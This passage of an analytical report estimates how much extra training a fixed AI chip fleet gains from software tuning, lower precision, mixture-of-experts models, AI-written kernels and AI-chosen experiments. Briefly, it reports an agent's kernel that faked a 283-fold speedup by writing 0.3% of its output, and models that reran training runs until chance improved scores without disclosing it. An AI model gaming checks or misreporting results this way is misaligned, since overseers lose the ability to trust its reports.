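Blackwell chips do have four-bit units, so an owner who trains in FP8 can still take that step. Suppose a fleet of 100,000 Blackwell chips trains dense models in FP8 and switches to NVFP4. In most of Nvidia's benchmarks, training then runs about 1.33 times as fast. Making up the loss gap uses some of that speed. For small gaps,

gain ≈ 1.33 × e^(−loss gap / slope)

Four-bit precision is worthwhile only if the loss gap is less than about 0.29 times the slope. That limit is 1.4% at a slope of 0.05, 0.6% at 0.02 and 0.3% at 0.01.

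With a gap of 0.3%, roughly what Nvidia measured on Nemotron 3 Ultra, the gain is 1.25 at the steepest of these slopes and 1.15 at the middle one, but the fleet does slightly worse than before at the shallowest. With the 1.5% gap at the end of Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run, using four bits would leave the fleet worse off at all three slopes. A fleet of this size presumably does large runs, where the loss curve is flatter, so the realistic gain may be close to nothing. For an MoE, the speedup is probably below 1.33 to begin with.

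### The assumptions that matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their central values. For each fleet, it shows the result for the assumption whose range changes the answer most. The Blackwell row uses a slope of 0.02.

| Fleet | Central gain | Assumption | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late adopter, dense models | 2.6 | MFU reaches 41% or 54%, not 50% | 2.1 | 2.8 |
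| Late adopter, MoE models | 8.5 | The MoE saves a factor of 4 or 11.5 in FLOP, not 7 | 4.8 | 14 |
| Advanced developer | 1.3 | MFU stays at 45% or reaches 55%, not 52% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Blackwell, FP8 to NVFP4 | 1.15 | The loss gap is 0.8% or zero, not 0.3% | 0.9 | 1.33 |

For the late adopter's MoE, running slowly reduces the combined gain as much as a low saving in FLOP does. If the model ran at the 163 TFLOP/s that Nvidia gets from GPT-OSS 120B on H100s, the gain would be 4.2.

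The gain also depends on the starting point. If the late adopter had begun at 41% MFU, or at 80% goodput, its gain with dense models would have been about 2.2 instead of 2.6. Even with good published benchmarks, an owner can't predict the gain without knowing the fleet's current MFU.

The assumption that every chip does pretraining matters even more. Suppose pretraining takes half of the late adopter's chip-hours and the other half goes to work that none of these methods speeds up. If the company keeps the two in proportion, it can do

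1 / (0.5/2.57 + 0.5) = 1.44

times as much of both. It could put all the freed time into pretraining instead, but then the other work wouldn't grow.

For the same reason, the late adopter's figure doesn't apply to all the computing outside the leading labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably isn't used to train language models, since Epoch AI's list of likely uses includes serving open models, recommending content, and generating images and video.

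### The gains in months of purchases

The value of a gain depends on how soon the owner could have bought the same computing power. The world's installed capacity is still growing fast, but more slowly than before. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. It roughly tripled during 2025, and Li's estimate for the year to mid-2026 is a factor of 2.6.

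Growth in installed capacity has slowed because sales growth has slowed. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023, but Epoch AI finds that it has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Installed capacity is the sum of past sales, so if sales keep growing at that pace, it will eventually grow at the same rate.

Spending and prices give a similar number. The largest cloud companies have been raising capital spending by about 70% a year, and each dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance than a year earlier. Together, these rates would multiply the computing power bought each year by about 2.5 (1.7 times 1.49). Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown in sales, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, which had no recorded sales by the end of July. Meanwhile, Broadcom,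 which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, double the second quarter's total, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

So 2.6 is the best current figure for growth in the installed stock, and the next year's could well be slightly lower. At a steady growth rate,

months of purchases = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(yearly growth)

Some companies' computing capacity grows faster than the world's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or about fourfold growth a year. The last column shows what the gains would be worth if money or chips became scarce and growth fell to 1.4 times a year.

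| Fleet | Gain | At OpenAI's rate (4×) | At the world's rate (2.6×) | In a shortage (1.4×) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late adopter, dense models | 2.6 | 8 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| Late adopter, MoE models | 8.5 | 18 months | 27 months | 76 months |
| Advanced developer | 1.3 | 2 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| Blackwell, FP8 to NVFP4 | 1.15 | 1 month | 2 months | 5 months |

A leading developer that improved its MFU and goodput as much as the table assumes would gain about as much as it would by getting its new chips running three months sooner. New chips can take about that long to start work. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing delivered hardware took about three months, though it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year.

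A 2.57-fold gain would give the late adopter as much extra computing as adding 157,000 H100s and running them as inefficiently as the first 100,000. At Epoch AI's average price of $25,000 each, those chips alone would cost $3.9 billion. Worldwide, the gain is small, equal on paper to about a week of Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026.

These conversions assume that the owner would run new chips as efficiently as it ran the old ones before the improvements. If learning to run Blackwell chips well takes a year, new purchases add less computing at first, and the improvements equal more months of purchases. An owner can also gain from both, because most of the software improvements carry over to the chips it buys next. A company that doubles its fleet and raises its efficiency by a factor of 1.3 does 2.6 times as much training.

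### Comparison with algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given quality. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that training efficiency improves about 3-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, also from a 2024 study. At 3-fold a year, the late adopter's 2.6-fold gain with dense models equals about ten months of algorithmic progress, and the advanced developer's 1.3-fold gain equals less than three months.

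The two kinds of gain hardly overlap. Measures of algorithmic progress count the FLOP a model needs, not how quickly the chips perform them. They therefore exclude gains from higher MFU, higher goodput and longer chip life. They also exclude the speed of FP8, because an eight-bit operation is still one FLOP. Only the saving from MoE models counts in both. An owner can therefore multiply the late adopter's 2.6-fold gain by the gain from a year of algorithmic progress, but multiplying the 8.5-fold gain in the same way could count the MoE saving twice.

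The published rates also include many improvements that none of the methods here provide, such as better data, better optimizers (the rules for adjusting parameters) and a better balance between model size and training text. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute in pretraining grows more than tenfold a year, but a factor of about 4.5 comes from using more physical computing. It adds another factor of 3 a year for improvements after pretraining, based on an informal estimate by Anthropic. An owner can adopt those improvements as easily on old chips as on new ones.

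None of these rates is well established. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less training compute, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method quite unreliable, partly because it can turn a short gap between two models into an absurd annual rate. For example, a fivefold saving within one month would count as a yearly factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

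*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) is more useful to an owner because it separates the sources of past progress. It estimates a total gain of about 3,360 times over a decade, or 2.3 times a year, compared with Ho and colleagues' 22,000 times, or 2.7 times a year, for the same period. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of the gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with Transformers, the attention-based design that nearly all language models now use. Training smaller models on more text contributed a factor of 3.7. Innovations that help equally at every scale contributed a combined factor of 2.6, the same as the late adopter gets from software tuning, FP8 and fewer interruptions.

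A company that bought H100s after 2022 almost certainly trains Transformers already, so it can't gain again from switching to them, which was the largest part of that progress. Without that switch, the decade's gain is about 10-fold, or 1.25-fold a year. The gain also depended on scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny amount of computing by current standards, the paper finds that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in ten years, less than the 32-fold improvement it attributes to hardware.

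## How quickly the gain runs out

A late adopter that makes its fleet 2.6 times as productive this year can't do the same again next year. Raising MFU from 35% to 50% gives 43% more training, but going from 50% to 60%, which is probably about as high as a dense BF16 run can get, gives only another 20%. The fleet stays faster after this one-time gain, but its speed stops rising. An improvement that compounded at 20% a year would take more than five years to reach a factor of 2.6, but it would then keep going.

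| Method | What follows the first gain |
| --- | --- |
| Higher MFU | Little, once a run nears the practical ceiling |
| Higher goodput | Little, since it can't exceed 100% |
| Fewer bits | One gain per format, ending at eight bits on H100s and four on Blackwell |
| Later retirement | Nothing, once the chips no longer cover their running costs |
| Mixture of experts | Perhaps a slow rise in leverage with larger budgets |
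| Better serving software | One gain per method, with more when model designs change |
| Better training methods | Further gains every year so far |

A series of one-time improvements can look like steady growth while it lasts. New chips and new model designs also create new room for tuning, because the first software for them is slow. An owner who buys no new chips gets that room only from new model designs.

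### Speed over time on the same chips

Patel and Nishball provide the clearest record for H100s, reporting the speed of GPT-3 175B on 128 chips with successive versions of Nvidia's software.

| | January 2024 | December 2024 | Gain in speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MFU in BF16 | 34% | 54% | 57% |
| MFU in FP8 | 29.5% | 39.5% | 34% |
| Speed of FP8 relative to BF16 | 1.74 | 1.46 | |

The last row accounts for FP8's higher peak rate. Tuning helped BF16 more than FP8, so the advantage of switching to FP8 shrank during the year. An owner who did both got 2.3 times the original speed. Multiplying the 57% gain from tuning by January's FP8 advantage would give 2.7, but that counts some of the same improvement twice.

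The gains then seem to shrink. Patel and Nishball found that Llama 3 8B sped up only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025, when H100s had been in mass deployment for almost two years. Nvidia's later FP8 figures for the 70B and 405B Llama models on H100s don't clearly improve on those from 2025 either. Serving followed a similar pattern. DeepSeek R1's speed on H200s didn't change over four months, while some B200 results doubled. Mixture-of-experts training probably had more room to improve on H100s in 2026, since one of Nvidia's runs of Qwen3 235B was a third faster than another on the same number of chips.

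Newer chips are still getting faster quickly through software. Nvidia reports that its Megatron Core software trained DeepSeek-V3 1.5 times as fast on GB300s as it had six months earlier, reaching 1,648 TFLOP/s per chip, about 37% of the chip's eight-bit peak. That pace can't last long, because another six months of it would bring the figure to 55%, a year to 82%, and eighteen months to an impossible 124%.

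Nvidia reports much larger gains for two other training programs on the same model and chips. TorchTitan became about six times as fast, and JAX nearly ten times as fast in six months. JAX's gain was so large because it started far behind. It ended at 1,025 TFLOP/s, so it must have started at little more than 100, and it was still slower than Megatron Core had been before its own improvement, at about 1,100. A JAX user could have had most of the gain at the start by switching programs.

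MLPerf is harder to use as a record of software progress, because entrants change their chips, cluster sizes and number formats between rounds. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that in round 6.0 the GB300 trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200. Nvidia credits faster four-bit arithmetic, more memory and a higher power limit, none of which an owner can add to an installed chip. The round's headline times also depend on cluster size. CoreWeave used 8,192 GB300s to train DeepSeek-V3 to the required quality in about two minutes. In earlier rounds, the one-time switch to four-bit arithmetic explains part of Blackwell's growing lead over Hopper.

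### Kernels written by AI

AI systems could extend the gains by doing the tuning themselves. Kernels are well suited to this because an AI agent can write one, check its output against a reference, time it and try again without waiting for a person.

Reported speedups range from a few percent to thirtyfold, depending heavily on the code the agent's work is compared with. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Baidu on five kernels for B200s. The best versions ran between 1.12 and 29.68 times as fast as the kernels supplied by a contest. Kernels that agents wrote with expert direction outperformed those they wrote alone.

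*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) reports a harder test. Its agent wrote the forward pass of attention for Hopper and Blackwell, and each kernel was compared with the fastest existing version in each setting, including Nvidia's own. The agent's kernels were on average 10% faster on Hopper and 7% faster on Blackwell. The Hopper kernel was faster in 121 of 182 settings. Experts had already worked on attention for Hopper for years, so the 10% gain shows that well-tuned code can still be improved, though not by much.

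As with FP8, a faster kernel saves time only on its own part of the work:

share of time saved = kernel's share of running time × (1 − 1/speedup)

Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve made an important matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1% (Google DeepMind, 2025). By the formula, that kernel took only about 5% of the training time.

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) measured these shares on A100s in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* They assumed that AI can't improve the standard programs for matrix multiplication and attention. That left 16% of the time open to improvement when training a 14-billion-parameter model. The share fell to 9% when running a 70-billion-parameter model, because larger models spend more of their time on large multiplications.

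Agarwal and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 write kernels for 56 standard operations. It beat the best existing version on 22 of them, with a median speedup of 1.235. These results would save roughly 1% of the running time of the language models they profiled. They also list savings of 1.3–2.5%, but those figures match the higher success rate and speedup from their separate test on recommendation models.

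The true limit is probably higher, since *Ask, Don't Equip* did improve on the standard attention programs. Attention can also take far more of the time in serving. For *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded live services at Alibaba and weighted the main attention operation at 36% of their benchmark, based on its share of GPU time. If that operation ran 10% faster, a service with that share would save about 3% of its GPU time.

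General coding agents didn't get that far on Alibaba's workloads. The best of six reached 10.7% of the speed the hardware allows, and none matched the kernels already in use. Yang and colleagues then built a specialised agent that has a library of optimization advice and restarts when its search stalls. In a small case study, it beat the hand-tuned versions of both attention operations tested.

Some reported speedups are false. Agarwal and colleagues found a kernel that scored 283 times the normal speed because it wrote only 0.3% of its output. The benchmark accepted the result because the correct values for the missing part were so close to zero. An owner who lets agents tune a fleet of chips needs stricter checks than this benchmark used.

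A fleet that experts have already tuned therefore seems to gain a few percent at a time from AI-written kernels. Google Cloud reports a similar result for scheduling, where a method that AlphaEvolve found recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. Less tuned code can gain much more. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models.

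AI also reduces the time and labor that tuning takes. *KernelEvolve* (2025), which describes Meta's system, reports speedups of 1.25 to 17 times on production workloads and a cut in development time from weeks to hours. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes agents that wrote and tuned expert and sparse-attention kernels for B200s without hand-written GPU code, using about 1.9 billion tokens. For H100 owners, the main benefit may be support for models that nobody would otherwise adapt to an old chip, such as Kimi K3, which lacked tuned programs for Hopper. But faster tuning mostly brings a fleet to its maximum performance sooner, so the one-time gains could run out within weeks if every owner can catch up that quickly.

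### Experiments chosen by AI

Better training methods have no such obvious limit, because they reduce the number of operations a model needs. Finding them takes experiments, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI chooses which ones to run. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them on one H100. Each attempt could use up to 40 H100-hours. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

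Their main measure is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs / GPU-hours the model needs for the same score

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including GPU time, while a human attempt cost $9,123.

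Suppose an owner spends a quarter of its chip-hours on experiments. At a multiplier of 2.3, it could get the same results from 11% of the fleet and use the other 14% for something else. This assumes the multiplier carries over from quick tests on one chip to the owner's research, which is doubtful. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54.

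Reaching a known score sooner also does not necessarily mean reaching a better one. Successive models' final scores, relative to the best expert's, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Most adjusted or combined published methods, some changed a published component, and none introduced a new one. The human submissions contained no inventions either, so 40 GPU-hours may be too few to produce one.

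*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that left more room for invention. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to find a new way of improving an already trained model. The target was the gain from SDPO, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. After an adjustment for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 found no useful improvement.

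Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, without making this clear in their write-ups. Newer models that probably knew the SDPO paper still failed to match its result. These results come from only one task, and Owen and Bye stress that models have improved very fast. But checking for inflated results takes people and chips, which reduces what an owner saves by using AI researchers.

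*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes narrow tasks where success is easy to test, on which agents make progress, from open-ended research. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares AI research to picking the lowest fruit first. It cites an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which agents found real improvements to a training program, but mostly by adjusting constants and sometimes by changing the random seed.

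Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* replies that most progress comes from such small steps. Anthropic regularly asks its newest model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Because the starting code is the same each time, the rise shows how much better the AI has become at tuning, but it doesn't mean that a fleet already running tuned code could become another 52 times faster.

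The history of training methods only partly supports Anthropic's reply. Without the switch to Transformers, the past decade's gain comes to only about 1.25-fold a year by one estimate. AI that makes many small improvements quickly could beat that rate, but to sustain a threefold yearly gain on fixed hardware, it would have to make them much faster than people did or find another change as large as the Transformer.

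### Whether the research needs more compute

Even excellent AI researchers have to run experiments. Suppose half the time in a research project goes to waiting for training runs. If AI did all the thinking and coding instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. Any further speedup would require faster or fewer runs.

It is hard to tell from recent history how tight this limit is, because research compute, staff and AI tools all grew together. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active researcher hit a record in August 2026. The rise coincided with heavier use of coding agents, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Ho and Whitfill, of Epoch AI, argue that the whole debate about AI-driven software progress is based on unreliable data, and that experiments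 are the best way to get better data.

In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra models, and the number of GPUs assigned to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, according to the company's own figures. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Researchers evidently had other useful work waiting for those chips, which suggests that compute was scarce, but the figures don't measure how much progress the extra work produced.

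How much compute researchers need depends on what they are trying to improve. An agent can time a kernel in seconds on one chip. Testing a new number format or model design takes long runs, because small tests miss problems that appear later. The ranking of four-bit recipes, for example, took well over 150 billion tokens to settle. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, or about 33,000 H100-hours at 40% MFU. That is as much compute as 800 attempts at a TasteVal task use.

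One such test would use nearly 5% of a month's computing on 1,000 H100s and 0.05% on 100,000. The owner of a large fleet can therefore keep testing ideas without adding chips. Tests also need to grow mainly because the final training runs do, and on a fixed fleet those runs soon stop growing. The owner could then keep the tests the same size, but would probably need more of them as the easy improvements ran out.

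To see how this affects the pace, suppose the first 10% gain takes a month of experiments and each further 10% gain takes twice as many experiments as the last.

| Number of 10% gains | Total gain | Month reached, constant efficiency | Month reached, efficiency doubling every three months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.33 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 15 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 31 | 9 |
| 6 | 1.77 | 63 | 12 |

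If experiments don't become more efficient, progress nearly stops. If AI makes them more efficient at the pace in TasteVal, a new gain arrives about every three months on the same chips. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI gets better at choosing experiments faster than the remaining problems get harder, and nobody has measured the difficulty of those problems well.

AI can also replace some experiments with reasoning. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments from earlier results in the same project. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the limit set by random variation, and would close 90% of it by 2030 if the current trend continues. In another test, they had Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments. Its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and the cost rose by 53%, though the uncertainty range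 for the multiplier includes no gain.

That thinking also uses chips. In August, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, used AI output worth over $600 a day at public prices. At October's H100 rent of $2.74 an hour, the same money would rent nine chips around the clock. If the number of chips is fixed, those used for this thinking have to be taken from experiments, training or serving customers.

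Methods that succeed in small experiments can also fall short at full scale. Anthropic gave AI agents a safety research problem: how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. With about $18,000 of compute, the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weakest and best possible results. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. But the agents' result didn't carry over cleanly to production-sized models.

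### Chinese developers under export controls

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The experience of Chinese developers is therefore the closest thing to a real test of how far better methods can substitute for additional chips.

DeepSeek-V3 is the strongest evidence that developers can train a competitive model with much less computing. DeepSeek trained it on H800s with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, an eleventh of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, yet its base model did better than Llama's on most benchmarks. Patel and Nishball put the cost of a DeepSeek training run at $5 million and the cost of pretraining the Llama model on H100s at $29.1 million.

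Most of the methods behind that result were one-time steps. DeepSeek used a sparse model, trained it in eight bits and wrote communication code that suited its network. It also published the methods, so developers with far more chips could use them too. Later published gains on the same class of chip are much smaller, such as those Zhejiang Lab got from fewer number conversions and four-bit storage.

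DeepSeek has kept finding ways to use less computing, especially for long texts, but it has also raised the number of active parameters in its models. Like its richer competitors, it has combined better methods with larger models.

Other Chinese companies are also trying to get more from the chips they have. Yang and colleagues took their data from Alibaba clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators. The clusters use Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, and another company's chip that they don't name. They describe both chips as having limited computing power but plenty of memory. Such chips suit decode better than training, so their owners have a strong reason to improve serving first.

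The best Chinese models remain some months behind the leading American ones. Jaffe and Sherburn, for example, left Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 out of their trend for frontier models. To convert a lag in months into a shortfall in effective compute, suppose the leaders' physical compute grows fourfold a year and their methods improve threefold, so their effective compute grows twelvefold. A six-month lag is then a shortfall of a factor of about 3.5. If a trailing developer had only a tenth of the leaders' chips, it must have made up the remaining factor of 2.9 in some other way.

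Efficiency wouldn't necessarily account for all of that 2.9, for several reasons:

- **Continued purchases.** Export controls slowed the growth of Chinese fleets but didn't freeze them. Nvidia sold the H800 there and then the H20.
- **Domestic chips.** Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system, for example, can serve DeepSeek's models. A count of Nvidia chips alone makes a developer look more efficient than it is.
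- **Learning from stronger models.** A developer can train on answers from a leading model and so benefit from compute that someone else paid for. It can also copy published methods without repeating the failed experiments behind them.
- **Selection.** DeepSeek is famous because it succeeded. Developers that had equally few chips and fell far behind attract less attention.

Ignoring any of these overstates the effect of efficiency. They also matter for an owner whose chip purchases stop. If its competitors keep buying, it can still learn from their models and papers, as Chinese developers do. In a worldwide shortage, it would have fewer large training runs elsewhere to learn from.
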